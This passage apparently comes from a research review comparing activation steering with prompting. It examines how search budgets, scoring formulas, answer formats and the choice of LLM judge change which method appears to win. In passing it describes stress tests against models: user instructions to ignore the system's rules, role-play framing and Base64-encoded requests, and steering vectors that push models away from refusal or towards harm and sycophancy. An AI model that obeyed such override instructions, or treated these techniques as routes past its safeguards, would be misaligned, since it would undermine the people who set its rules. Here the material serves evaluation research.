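Searching over layers as well as strengths multiplies the number of settings to test. Robertson and colleagues considered nine strengths and every layer, which gives about 720 combinations for the largest model. With 100 questions each, a full grid would need 72,000 answers for one concept. They instead allowed 50 trials and used an optimiser that picks each new setting based on earlier results. Across the three models, it took an average of 13.7 trials to get within 5 per cent of the best score found in the run. Limiting the search to the 15 layers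 with the most consistent directions cut the average to 8.2 trials, which reduced the number of answers needed from about 1,370 to 820.

The final scores barely changed on average, but the restriction noticeably hurt 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, in the worst case by 10.8 points on a 100-point scale. The savings are also harder to achieve in practice than to measure afterwards, because a user who stops after eight trials does not know whether the next one would have been much better.

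Studies rarely search over prompts as they do over steering strengths. Jørgensen and Hansen say that prompting has no parameters to select. It has no strength setting, but its wording can be varied. AxBench uses one generated prompt per concept, and Heyman and Vandeputte's rerun does the same.

Robertson and colleagues tested five prompts per concept, but they treat the two methods differently. Their main prompting baseline is the average of the five prompts. They call the best of the five an optimistic upper bound, because picking it uses the evaluation questions. Yet for steering, they report the best score from 50 attempts, also chosen using the same 100 evaluation questions. To treat both methods the same way, they could have compared the best prompt with the best steering setting, or held out questions for both.

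Averaged over the 20 concepts on the 27-billion-parameter model, the best prompt scores 89.3, which is 3.3 points above the mean prompt's 86.0. For apathy, the gap is 12.7 points (76.4 against 63.7). Some of this is luck, but averaging each score over 100 questions limits how much. If scores vary by about 10 points from question to question, luck would add at most about 1.2 points to the best of five prompts, and most of the gain would come from better prompts.

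One practical argument for searching more on the steering side is that a badly chosen strength can ruin an otherwise good vector, while most sensible prompts work reasonably well. Another is that strength is a single number, which a script can vary automatically. But a script can also try 14 generated prompts, and both methods would then use 70,000 answers per site.

An equal search over prompts would probably not change the result where one method is far ahead, but it could where the scores are close. For example, all-layer PSR leads prompting by at most 0.066 on AxBench's 9B model. If the true scores of 14 prompts for the same concept had a standard deviation of only 0.05, the best prompt would beat the average by about 0.085. A researcher who chose a prompt using five noisy answers from each would get only part of that gain, so they would need more test instructions, or larger differences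 between prompts, to overturn PSR's lead.

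## Does the winner depend on what is measured?

A researcher can reverse a comparison without changing a single answer, simply by scoring something else. Suppose a judge gives a steered answer 2 for concept, 1 for relevance to the instruction and 1 for fluency, and gives a prompted answer 1, 2 and 2. Steering wins on the concept rating. On the composite score it loses:

steering: 3 / (1/2 + 1/1 + 1/1) = 1.2

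prompting: 3 / (1/1 + 1/2 + 1/2) = 1.5

The reversal happens because two of the three ratings measure the quality of the text and only one measures the concept. The harmonic mean doesn't cause it, since prompting also wins on an ordinary average, by 1.67 to 1.33. If the researcher first averaged relevance and fluency into a single quality rating, the methods would tie at 1.33 on the harmonic mean and at 1.5 on the ordinary average.

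### What a composite score can conceal

Each rating is 0, 1 or 2, so the composite score of a single answer can only be 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. The largest step is from 0 to 1, so a method's average depends heavily on how often it avoids a rating of 0. An average of 0.9 could come from a method that gets three ratings of 1 on 90 per cent of answers and scores 0 on the rest, or from one that is perfect on 45 per cent and scores 0 on the rest. Someone who sees only one answer would probably prefer the first method, but someone who can generate three and keep the best might prefer the second, which would produce at least one perfect answer 83 per cent of the time if the attempts were independent.

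The large first step also helps explain why PSR beat prompting on AxBench's 2B model despite losing relevance. Prompting's average concept rating was 0.719, so at least 28 per cent of its answers scored 0 for concept. Raising that rating to 1 adds at least a full point to an answer's composite score, provided its other ratings are not 0. Lowering relevance from 2 to 1 in an otherwise perfect answer reduces the score by only half a point.

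Steering can also raise the composite score while lowering the quality of some answers. In the human ratings from *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, the steered answer was less fluent than the unsteered one on about a third of instructions and less relevant on about two fifths. Steering still gets a much higher composite score, because an unsteered answer rarely contains the concept and so usually scores 0.

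### The order of averaging

The order of averaging can decide the winner. If steering is rated 2, 2 and 2 on half its answers and 0, 2 and 2 on the rest, it scores 1.0 when the researcher averages the answers' composite scores, but 1.5 when the researcher averages each rating across answers first and then computes the composite. A prompted model rated 1, 2 and 1 on every answer scores 1.2 either way, so it beats steering under the first method and loses under the second.

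Averaging the ratings first never gives a lower score than averaging the composites, and it favours methods whose answers vary a lot, because it raises their scores most. It also combines the concept ratings of some answers with the relevance ratings of others, so the score doesn't correspond to any actual answer. Jørgensen and Hansen calculate a composite for each answer before averaging, as do Yang and colleagues and *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), which uses AxBench's three ratings to test its own steering vectors.

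For example, when each answer was scored separately and the scores were then averaged, PSR beat the rerun prompt by 0.871 to 0.720 on the 2B model. If both methods had an average fluency rating of 1.5, combining that with their published average concept and relevance ratings would instead give about 1.30 and 1.14. The lead would barely change, but both scores would rise by more than 0.4. A reader comparing scores from two papers that averaged at different stages could therefore see a large difference where none exists.

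### Choosing an answer and writing one

Many steering studies show the model a question with lettered options and record how steering changes the probabilities of the letters, without having the model write anything. The effect of steering is usually measured as the change in the logit difference between the target option and the other option. A logit is the raw score that a model computes for each possible next token before converting the scores to probabilities. If the target option's logit exceeds the other option's by d, the target is e^d times as probable.

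This measure needs no judge and no sampling, but it records a preference for a letter, which is not always a preference for its meaning. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, separated the two. They built difference-in-means vectors from questions about whether a behaviour in a described social situation was taboo (A), normal (B) or expected (C). They then reassigned the letters without changing the vectors. A vector that represents "expected" should favour whichever letter now has that meaning, while one that represents the letter C should still favour C.

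Averaged over four models, the vectors mostly steered towards particular letters rather than the meanings assigned to them. With the original assignment, they moved the difference in log-probability (for single letters, the same as the logit difference) by 4.63 towards the target. With the five other assignments, they moved it by 3.00 to 4.13 towards the target's old letter, but by only −0.97 to 2.18 towards its meaning. In two of the five, steering pushed the models away from the intended meaning. Steering also didn't improve the models' judgement of context. With the original letters, the models ranked two situations correctly by how acceptable the behaviour was slightly less often than they did with random vectors.

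The pattern is common but not universal. When Gao and colleagues varied the letters and the order of the options together, one of the four models, Qwen2.5-7B, tended to choose by meaning. On a different set of moral judgements, the four models also chose by meaning on average.

Gao and colleagues also built a second vector by averaging the vectors from all six letter assignments. With the original letters, the first vector had a much larger effect than the second, 4.62 against 1.26. When the model had to complete the answer with the label itself, such as "expected", the second vector had the larger effect, 3.91 against 2.85. Which vector a researcher would choose therefore depends on the answer format.

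Gao and colleagues tested whether a change in the probabilities of the answer letters predicts a change in what the model writes. They used published vectors for three behaviours in two Llama-2 chat models. In the table, the multiple-choice column gives the change in log-probability difference, and the written column gives the change in the median of three judges' 0–10 ratings. The two scales differ, so only the direction of the effects is comparable.

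| Behaviour | Model | Multiple choice | Written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 7B | 2.82 | 0.29 |
| | 13B | 3.81 | 2.72 |
| Refusal | 7B | 2.80 | −0.36 |
| | 13B | 3.76 | 0.10 |
| Sycophancy | 7B | −0.29 | 1.74 |
| | 13B | −0.66 | 0.49 |

On multiple choice, the refusal vector looks about as effective as the hallucination vector, but it did not make either model refuse more in written answers. The sycophancy vector looks ineffective or counterproductive on multiple choice, but it made the 7B model's written answers clearly more sycophantic. The hallucination vector increased hallucination on both tests, although the increase in written answers is clear only for the 13B model.

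Weak steering probably doesn't explain the missing refusals, because the written test used twice the strength. The choice of questions may matter more. One of the three judges recorded no change in refusals, which would make sense if these models almost always, or almost never, refuse such questions.

Gao and colleagues' results show that a multiple-choice result is weak evidence about written answers. They did not test prompting, so their results cannot show that the answer format changes whether prompting or steering wins.

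### Inputs on which steering backfires

The average can also rise while steering makes many cases worse. Suppose four inputs each have a logit difference of −1, so the model picks the target option on none of them. Steering raises two of them by 6 and lowers the other two by 1, for an average gain of 2.5. A prompt raises all four by 1.5. Steering produces the larger average gain, but the steered model picks the target option on only two inputs, while the prompted model picks it on all four.

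Steering often moves inputs in the opposite direction to the one intended. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) named this "anti-steerability" and found it in almost half the inputs in many of its datasets. Much of the variation between inputs came from superficial features such as how the question presented the target option, which fits Gao and colleagues' later finding about letters. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), vectors built from several types of prompt all raised the average logit difference, but each type moved between 29 and 43 per cent of samples the wrong way. On the six least steerable datasets, the share was around half.

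A fall in the logit difference from 6.0 to 5.9 counts as a backfire, though the model still picks the target more than 99 per cent of the time. Steering therefore did not necessarily change the answer for the worse on the third of inputs where it backfired. The effect of a shift on the target's probability depends on its starting point as well as its size. Raising the difference from −1 to 1 takes the probability from 27 to 73 per cent, while raising it from 3 to 5 takes it only from 95 to 99 per cent. Most readers would find the share of answers that flip in each direction more useful than the share of logit differences that fall.

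A developer may be able to predict when steering will be unreliable. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 two-option datasets with one Llama-2 model. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences from individual training pairs pointed in similar directions, and when the vector separated positive from negative examples well. A developer can check both before steering the model.

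It is unclear whether prompting backfires less often, because this work measures only steering. Prompts can backfire, as the short truthfulness prompt did on Gemma-2-9B in the contrastive covariance experiments.

### Summaries

Summarisation is a good test of whether the measure matters because a summary can have the requested tone and still be wrong about the article. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, used difference-in-means vectors to control the topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity of summaries of chats, news and scientific papers. They tested 13 models with up to 70 billion parameters. Separate tools scored the target property, variety of wording and similarity to reference summaries.

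The table shows their results for the smallest Llama model on news articles. Lower readability scores mean simpler text.

| Property | Neutral prompt | Encouraging prompt | Steering, strength 1 | Steering, strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Sentiment | −0.08 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| Readability | 6.00 | 5.00 | 4.94 | 5.40 |

Strong steering is far ahead of prompting if only sentiment is measured. But prompting had almost no effect on quality, while strong steering made the models repeat themselves and invent facts. When steered towards positive sentiment, they sometimes added happy events that the article did not mention. Invented events raise the sentiment score just as real ones do, so some of strong steering's apparent advantage in control comes from fabrication.

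On the 8-billion-parameter Llama, quality stayed steady up to a sentiment strength of about 1.5 and then fell. Steering reduced quality less in larger models, so the smallest model's lead at strength 2 probably came with some loss of quality. At strength 1, the encouraging prompt produced slightly more positive summaries than steering did.

Braun and colleagues conclude that prompting offers weaker control, but in their detailed results this holds mainly for small models. On larger models, the two methods were about equal. Combining them gave the strongest control. With Gemma 12B, the combination moved sentiment by about 0.5 at a steering strength of 0.5, while steering alone needed a strength of about 1.5 to do the same. The combination also made the damage worse at high strengths, so its advantage depends on keeping the strength moderate.

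### Effects on other behaviour

The quality measures so far concern the steered answer itself, but a developer also needs to know whether steering a model towards one behaviour changes others. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) steered three models to be more harmful, less biased or less prone to hallucination, and tested them on 17 datasets covering seven areas of safety and ability. Social behaviours such as sycophancy changed most, while reasoning stayed largely stable, so a researcher who tested only reasoning would have missed most of the side effects.

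The formula for side effects also matters. Siu and colleagues square the change on each dataset outside the target area, average the squares and take the square root, so even an improvement counts as a side effect. Yang and colleagues record losses as positive and gains as negative. If steering raises one test score by 10 points and lowers another by 10, the first formula gives a side effect of 10, while a simple average of signed losses gives 0. The first formula suits a developer who wants everything else to stay the same. A signed average is enough for one who cares only about overall damage, though the separate scores are still worth checking because better mathematics does not make up for worse safety.

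Side effects can also grow in new conditions while control of the target concept looks unchanged. Yang and colleagues tested methods on requests in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Outside English, the models often still expressed the target concept, but their answers became less relevant and less fluent. Measuring only whether the models expressed the concept would have made steering seem to transfer well.

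*FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sets requirements that resemble those of a deployed product. It fixes one steering strength in advance, then tests whether a method controls the behaviour, preserves general ability and keeps working when the request changes form, for example through role-play instructions or encoded text. Few combinations of method and model passed more than one of these three tests. The third test depends on the worst condition, so a method that keeps most of its effect on average can still fail.

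That is a reasonable standard for a product that must never lose control, but may be too strict for one that only needs a friendly tone. The worst results came from questions encoded in Base64, which turns text into strings of letters and digits. The models often chose the target answer about half the time there, so they may have been unable to read the question. A prompted model might have done no better. Neither benchmark tests prompting, so they can add only so much to a comparison. Of the three groups, only Yang and colleagues measured the side effects of both methods.

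### Long answers and long conversations

Short tests can miss failures that take time to appear. AxBench, for example, stops every answer at 128 tokens, so it cannot detect answers that fail to end even with much higher limits. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) allowed 2,056 tokens, and 4,096 on a second attempt if an answer reached that limit. On Llama 3.1, 7 of 24 answers steered away from refusal and 5 of 24 steered towards hallucination still did not end. The paper excluded the affected prompts before judging, which removed only 12 of 288 sets of answers, all from these two conditions. If the remaining 17 answers in the refusal condition had all succeeded, the success rate would have been 100 per cent of the judged answers but 71 per cent of the original 24.

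The choice of measure matters just as much over a long conversation. In the 20-turn test of contrastive covariance steering, the steered model ended ahead of the system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) on the joint measure of concept and fluency. But the two methods failed for different reasons:

| Method | Concept present, start to end | Fluent, start to end | Both, start to end |
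|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive covariance steering | 95% to 98% | 98% to 83% | 93% to 80% |
| System prompt | 91% to 71% | 100% to 100% | 91% to 71% |
| Difference in means | 51% to 50% | 65% to 13% | 36% to 10% |

At the end of the conversation, contrastive covariance steering scores 27 points higher than prompting on the concept, 17 points lower on fluency and 9 points higher on both together. If each of the 30 conversations per method counts as one observation, the 27-point gap is about three standard errors and the 9-point gap is less than one. The evidence that the prompt's influence faded is therefore much stronger than the evidence that steering was more useful overall.

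The result also depends on the vector. With a plain difference-in-means vector, the concept stayed at about the same level, but the model fell into repetition and lost nearly all its fluency. The test also does not show that a prompt's effect must fade, since a developer could repeat the instruction every few turns.

### Which measures can replace one another?

Some of these measures answer different practical questions, so a disagreement between them is informative.

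| Question | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Does the vector influence the concept at all? | Concept rating or logit difference, compared with random vectors of the same length |
| Will a user get a good answer? | Composite score for each answer, or the share that reach a minimum on every rating |
| How often will it make things worse? | Share of inputs that change for the worse, and by how much |
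| Will the model change in other ways? | Separate tests of ability and safety |
| Will the control last? | The same ratings late in a long answer or conversation |

An interpretability researcher may care only about the first question, and a developer about the other four. If steering wins on the first question and prompting wins on the second, both results can be correct.

Other measures are close to interchangeable. The geometric mean, which is the cube root of the three ratings' product, ranks individual answers in the same order as the harmonic mean. In the summarisation study, two sentiment tools gave similar scores, and three measures of topic rose together up to a steering strength of 2. If the winner changes when a researcher swaps one such measure for another, the lead was probably too small to support a conclusion.

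Measures that give similar results on ordinary text can give conflicting results on damaged text. When Braun and colleagues combined prompting with steering at strengths above 2 on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the text degraded so much that their readability measures gave conflicting results about its complexity. Strong steering damages text this way far more often than prompting does, so two measures that are interchangeable for prompted answers may not be for steered ones.

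## Does the winner depend on who judges the answers?

Replacing the judge can change how high the scores are overall, the verdicts on individual answers, or the ranking of the methods, and one of these can change without the others.

Suppose two judges rate two prompted answers and two steered ones for the concept, on a scale from 0 to 2. The first judge gives the prompted answers 2 and 0 and the steered answers 1 and 0. The second gives the prompted answers 0 and 2 and the steered answers 0 and 1. They disagree about every answer, yet both give prompting an average of 1 and steering an average of 0.5.

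Two judges can also agree on nearly every answer and still pick different winners. Suppose each method produces 100 answers, and the judges agree on 190 of the 200. If the other ten are all steered answers that the second judge rates one point higher, steering's average rises by 0.1. Several of the leads reported on AxBench are smaller than that, so a judge that scores one method higher could reverse them.

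### How much do judges differ?

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, built 120 judges by combining ten recent models, three levels of detail in the judge's instructions and four rating scales. In one task, each judge rated the sentiment or toxicity of about 500 sentences that people had already rated from 1 to 7. On average, a judge's mean score was only 0.11 points away from the human mean.

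In the other task, the judges saw 600 difficult questions with the correct answers and decided whether a model's response was right. They were 96.5 per cent accurate on average but made different kinds of mistakes. Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of a judge's errors in which it accepts a wrong response. Leniency was 97.2 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash and 41.1 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra.

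That figure describes only the judges' errors, and both judges made few. Out of 3,600 verdicts, Gemini made 214 errors, about 208 of them too generous and 6 too strict. GPT-5.6 Terra made 158, about 65 too generous and 93 too strict. Gemini therefore marked about 230 more responses as correct than GPT-5.6 Terra did, which is 6.4 per cent of the total. That gap is much smaller than 56 points, but a developer comparing two systems scored by different judges could still mistake it for a real difference between the systems.

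Vaugrante and Hagendorff conclude that the judge model is the largest source of variation in both tasks. The evidence is strong for the question-answering task, where more detailed instructions also lowered leniency from 81.3 to 52.4 per cent. It is less clear for the ratings, where changing the scale moved a judge's average score by 0.13 points, changing the model by 0.11 and changing the instructions by 0.10. Much of the effect of scale came from one scale, from −3 to 3, on which judges overrated toxicity.

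Disagreement was greatest on the 47 responses that were hardest to classify, where replacing only the judge model changed the verdict 36.5 per cent of the time. Judges in steering studies probably face more cases like these, since it is harder to say whether an explanation of natural selection expresses "enjoyable experiences" than whether an answer gives the right number.

A newer or larger judge is not always better. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, audited eight judges on four datasets with human labels and found that no judge was best on every dataset. In the Qwen3 family, increasing the model's size from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters raised accuracy on one dataset from 46 to 62 per cent, but increasing it from 1.7 to 32 billion made almost no difference on another. Four successive releases of the MiniMax model showed no reliable improvement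 from one to the next.

The audit also found that stronger judges were less biased, though not neutral. Swapping the order of two answers changed 32 per cent of the smallest judge's verdicts and 14.7 per cent of those from the strong MiniMax-M2.7. AxBench avoids this order effect by rating each answer separately. Its judge could still favour long answers, although the 128-token limit leaves little room for that.

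Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Three judges that are each right 70 per cent of the time would reach a correct majority 78 per cent of the time if their errors were independent, but only 70 per cent if they always made the same errors. In the audit, one judge asked repeatedly came close to always making the same errors. For the smallest Qwen3 model, five votes raised accuracy only from 46.3 to 48.2 per cent. Panels of different models also gained less than they would have if their errors were independent. Averaging worked better for Vaugrante and Hagendorff than voting did in the audit. Combining three judges built on different models reduced their average deviation from human ratings by 35 to 37 per cent.

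Neither study included steered text, which is often damaged in ways that ordinary model output is not. We therefore cannot infer from these results how much judges disagree about steered text.

### Three judges, 88,000 answers

Robertson and colleagues checked their judge on the answers they cared about by having three models score 88,000 saved answers from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. For each of 20 concepts, there were 500 prompted answers and 100 answers at each of 39 combinations of layer and steering strength. Because all three models scored the same answers, any difference in the scores came from the judge.

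The average concept score was 59.2 out of 100 with Gemma 3 12B as the judge, 47.7 with GPT-4.1 mini and 40.1 with Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. A fixed pass mark of 50 would give different results with different judges. But the judges mostly agreed about which settings expressed a concept more strongly, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.94 between their average scores for each setting.

The judges agreed less often about which setting was best. All three picked the same combination of layer and strength for 9 of the 20 concepts, two of the three agreed for another 7, and all three differed for the remaining 4. Robertson and colleagues found that the scores of the chosen settings were still strongly correlated across judges, so these disagreements probably made little difference to which concepts looked easy to steer.

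The choice of judge matters more when steering is compared with prompting, because researchers use the judge's scores both to help choose the steering strength and to evaluate the result, whereas a single fixed prompt is only evaluated. If a researcher tunes steering with one judge and rescores the saved answers with another, steering may do somewhat worse against prompting simply because tuning with the second judge would have led to a different strength. A fair test of the second judge would also use its scores to choose the strength.

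Robertson and colleagues do not report whether the gap between prompting and steering holds when the judge changes, although they could have checked this with the 10,000 prompted answers in this set. Their correlations pool prompted and steered answers, their ranking of the best settings leaves out prompting, and they give no separate prompting score for each judge. Their evidence does support the ordering of steering settings.

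### Agreement on the leader, disagreement on the answers

Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) had to judge a subtler effect in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*. They steered a small Llama model towards one of four values, such as social justice, when it answered questions about climate change. A steering vector for one value tends to increase the others too, so they removed the overlap between the vectors.

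The judge, a DeepSeek model, compared each steered answer with an unsteered one and picked the one that put more emphasis on a given value. The net steering effect is how often the steered answer won on the target value minus how often it won on the other three. With the best method, the steered answer won 56.8 per cent of comparisons on the target and 42.9 per cent on the others, for a net effect of about 14 percentage points.

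Pan and colleagues then had GPT-4o rejudge nine steering methods on 50 of the questions. The leading method scored 15.25 per cent with DeepSeek and 15.42 per cent with GPT-4o. On individual comparisons, though, the two judges gave the same verdict (steered, unsteered or tie) only 59.2 per cent of the time. They would have agreed about 33 per cent of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance two judges achieve:

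κ = (0.592 − 0.328) / (1 − 0.328) = 0.393

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, so this is modest.

The two judges' averages can still agree because disagreements in opposite directions cancel out. The match for the leading method is partly luck, since this much disagreement, spread at random over 200 comparisons on the target value and 600 on the others, would typically make its two scores differ by 3 or 4 percentage points. The method ranked first with both judges because its lead was large, at 8.5 points with DeepSeek and 7.3 with GPT-4o.

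The other eight methods scored much closer together, and their order changed a good deal between the two judges. One, which used a classifier's weights as its steering vectors, rose from eighth place to second as its score went from 1.50 to 8.08 per cent. The rank correlation between the two judges for these eight methods is only about 0.3. A researcher could rely on either judge to identify the winner here, but not the third-place method.

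The wording of the judge's question mattered as well. Pan and colleagues had DeepSeek compare corrected and uncorrected steering directly on 50 cases. The corrected version won 20 times when they asked which answer placed more emphasis on the value, 24 times when they asked which expressed it more strongly, and 33 times when they asked which prioritised it more. A small change in wording can therefore change the winner when the methods are close. These counts do not show which method is better, because the cases were selected to be evenly balanced.

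In this study, prompting with a written instruction to emphasise the value had a net effect of 16.9 per cent on the full set of 200 questions, compared with 14.0 per cent for the best steering method. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). GPT-4o rejudged nine methods, but not prompting. Changing the judge moved two of those nine by more than 5 points, so it could easily close or double the 2.9-point gap between prompting and steering.

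### What human raters agreed with

When judges disagree, human ratings are a natural way to decide between them. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* includes a study in which 23 people rated 296 answers from four steering methods and the unsteered model, on ten AxBench concepts. The raters saw the same text and used the same three scales as the judge, Qwen2.5-32B. They did not know which method had produced each answer.

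The human ratings put all five methods in the same order as the judge did. Contrastive covariance steering, the paper's own method, averaged a composite score of 1.01 from both.

Agreement on single answers was weaker. The rank correlation between human and judge ratings was 0.55 for both concept and relevance, and 0.19 for fluency. People gave 77 per cent of the answers the top fluency rating of 2, while the judge gave 59 per cent of them only a 1. The fluency correlation is low partly because the human ratings were mostly 2, which left little variation to correlate with.

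The human ratings were noisy too. Of the 296 answers, 202 had only one rater. Where several people rated the same answer, they gave identical concept ratings 55 per cent of the time. No judge could match individual raters very closely when the raters disagreed this much, so a correlation of 0.55 is better than it looks.

The researchers told the raters to ignore whether the concept belonged in the answer, because without this instruction people marked down the out-of-place insertions that steering is meant to produce. The instruction makes sense for checking whether a judge applies AxBench's definition of success. But the raters' agreement does not show that users would like the steered answers, and the need for the instruction suggests that many would not.

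The study also included no prompted answers. It gives good evidence that the judge can tell a strong steering method from a weak one, but it did not test whether people and the judge would agree when comparing steering with prompting.

### Why agreement about steering is not enough

Steering methods tend to fail in similar ways, with awkward insertions, repetition and loss of relevance. A judge that is too harsh on repetition will lower the scores of most steering methods but may leave their order intact. An error that affects all steering methods alike cannot be detected by ranking them against each other. The same harshness would increase prompting's lead, though, because prompted answers are rarely repetitive.

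The fluency ratings in the human study show how this could change a result. Suppose the judge rates a steered answer 2 for concept, 2 for relevance and 1 for fluency, and a prompted answer 1, 2 and 2. Both composite scores are 1.5. If a person gives the steered answer 2 for fluency and otherwise agrees with the judge, its composite score rises to 2 and steering wins.

But the judge may be equally strict with prompted answers. Many AxBench answers stop mid-sentence because of the token limit, and the researchers told the human raters to disregard this. If the judge marks down cut-off answers from either method, both methods would score higher with human raters. Only human ratings of prompted answers could show which explanation is right.

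High correlations between judges across many settings don't rule out a bias for or against prompting either. Robertson and colleagues had 40 settings for each concept, and only one of them was prompting. If two judges agreed perfectly except that one gave prompting 15 extra points, and the scores of the settings had a standard deviation of about 30, the correlation between the judges would fall only from 1 to about 0.997. The correlations they found, from 0.82 to 0.94, are therefore compatible with a large bias.

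It is hard to guess which method any bias would favor. With the Gemma judge, prompted answers averaged about 92 out of 100 for the concept. GPT-4.1 mini and Nova gave lower scores overall. Prompting's lead would grow if these two judges were strict mainly about faint or clumsy mentions of a concept, because steering would then lose more points. But if they were more sparing with very high scores, prompting could lose more points than steering.

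Prompting's lead over difference in means on AxBench is so large that a different competent judge seems unlikely to remove it. Close results are the most likely to change with the judge, including those between prompting and the best recent steering methods.

A change of judge may also affect Jørgensen and Hansen's comparison of SAEs with AxBench's published LoRA scores. They name GPT-4o as their judge, while AxBench used the smaller GPT-4o-mini. If they did use the larger model, the SAE and LoRA scores came from different judges, and some of the apparent similarity could arise because one judge was stricter than the other. Rescoring the original LoRA answers with the same judge would settle this without generating new answers.

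### When one model family writes the prompt and marks the answer

In many comparisons, models from the same company write the steering prompt and judge the result. Jørgensen and Hansen followed AxBench's procedure and had GPT-4o-mini write a prompt telling Gemma to include the target concept, and the judge they name is also an OpenAI model. In Robertson and colleagues' study, GPT-5 wrote the prompts and GPT-4.1 mini was one of the three judges.

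Using a judge from the same model family as the prompt writer could favour prompting if related models interpret concepts in similar ways. Given the label "references to rental services and associated equipment", a prompt writer might tell the model to mention tool hire and lease agreements. A judge from the same family might associate the label with the same examples and give the answer full marks. A steering vector might instead make the model write about returning a borrowed car, which a judge from another family might accept more readily than the same-family judge would.

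This differs from self-preference, the known tendency of some judges to favour their own writing. Here Gemma writes the answers and the OpenAI model writes only the instructions, so any advantage would have to come through the prompt. Steering could sometimes share that advantage. GPT-4o-mini also wrote AxBench's training texts, and Robertson and colleagues build their vectors from answers to the same GPT-5 prompts that serve as their prompting baseline. Steering can therefore reflect the same interpretation of the concept, though perhaps less precisely.

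Vaugrante and Hagendorff found a possible sign in their question-answering task that a judge model favours responses from its own model family. Gemini 3.7 Flash was by far the most lenient judge, and an earlier Gemini model had written all the responses. Without responses from other models, they could not tell whether Gemini 3.7 Flash favours Gemini responses or is lenient with all responses.

A researcher would need prompts from at least two model families, and judges from the same two, to separate a judge's general leniency from an advantage for prompts from its own family. Suppose prompts written by an OpenAI model score 0.95 with an OpenAI judge and 0.85 with a Google judge, while prompts written by a Google model score 0.88 and 0.86. The OpenAI judge scores both sets higher, by 0.10 for prompts from its own family and 0.02 for the others. The extra 0.08 would be evidence of a shared-family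 advantage. Scoring the steered answers with both judges would then show how much of prompting's lead depends on that advantage.

None of the rescorings described here makes this comparison, so the bias is plausible but its size is unknown. Robertson and colleagues' saved scores would allow a partial check, because two of their three judges come from companies other than OpenAI. If prompting's lead were clearly larger with GPT-4.1 mini than with Gemma or Nova, the full test would be worth running. That result alone would not prove the bias, because all their prompts came from GPT-5 and the three judges may differ in other ways.

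## How strong were the prompts and finetuned models on the other side?

A prompting or finetuning score measures one particular prompt or way of training, so a steering method can win because the researcher wrote a weak prompt or trained the finetuned model badly.

### One sentence, a paragraph or worked examples

AxBench's prompts are fairly elaborate. Wu, Arora and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini each concept and asked for a prompt that would make the model refer to the concept even where it seemed out of place. For "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences", the prompt is about 80 words long and includes suggestions for handling questions about the weather and work. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* used a short instruction with a slot for the concept.

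The extra effort may not have mattered much on AxBench topics. The short instruction scored 1.03 on Gemma-2-9B, close to AxBench's 1.075, although the two scores used different judges and different numbers of concepts. But the same approach backfired on truthfulness, so a paper that uses one template for several kinds of concept will probably understate how well prompting works on some of them.

Zero-shot prompts are also at a disadvantage because they contain no example answers, while a steering vector is typically built from dozens. Few-shot prompts reduce this disadvantage. In Xu and colleagues' personality tests, adding three pairs of examples to the prompt eliminated RePS's lead on two of three models.

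The position of the prompt can matter as much as its content. Wu, Yu and colleagues told models not to do 20 things that a script can mostly check, such as writing in capitals or adding hashtags, and gave them requests that invited the banned behaviour. They placed the ban before or after the request. In a second test, the user also told the model to ignore its instructions. Scores run from 0 to 2, and the steering column gives the best vector's score for each model.

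| Model | Test | Ban before request | Ban after request | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Ordinary | 0.924 | 1.220 | 1.198 |
| | Attack | 0.561 | 0.320 | 0.952 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Ordinary | 0.769 | 0.815 | 1.104 |
| | Attack | 0.427 | 0.171 | 0.870 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Ordinary | 0.774 | 0.815 | 0.969 |
| | Attack | 0.275 | 0.135 | 0.734 |

On the 9B model, moving the ban turns prompting's clear loss to steering into a narrow win. Under one attack, however, the same move makes prompting worse on all three models. Wu, Yu and colleagues moved the ban to strengthen the prompt, and this worked against another attack, which fills the context with examples of the banned behaviour. Neither position is best in every case, so a fair test would try both.

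The spread among Robertson and colleagues' five prompts for apathy suggests that wording matters too. Heyman and Vandeputte compared the activations produced by different prompts that all asked Llama-3.2-3B to be sycophantic. From layer 10 onwards, the activations from two such prompts differed from each other more than those from all-layer PSR differed from those of the prompt it imitated. Different activations need not produce different answers, but the result is a reason to doubt that one prompt can represent prompting in general.

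### Scores copied from AxBench

Several papers compare a new steering method with a prompting score that somebody else measured.

| Comparison | Prompt | Prompting score |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | AxBench's | Copied for concepts seen in training |
| Wu, Yu and colleagues | AxBench's method | Apparently copied for Gemma 2, new for Gemma 3 |
| Heyman and Vandeputte, AxBench | AxBench's | Copied in the main table, rerun for the separate ratings |
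| Heyman and Vandeputte, other tests | Written for each trait or format | New |
| Jørgensen and Hansen | AxBench's method, new concepts | New |
| *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces* | Short template | New |
| Yang and colleagues | One by a language model, one template | New |

Wu, Yu and colleagues do not mark their Gemma 2 prompting scores as copied, but all four match AxBench's to three decimal places. A rerun would be unlikely to match that closely, because the models sample their answers at random.

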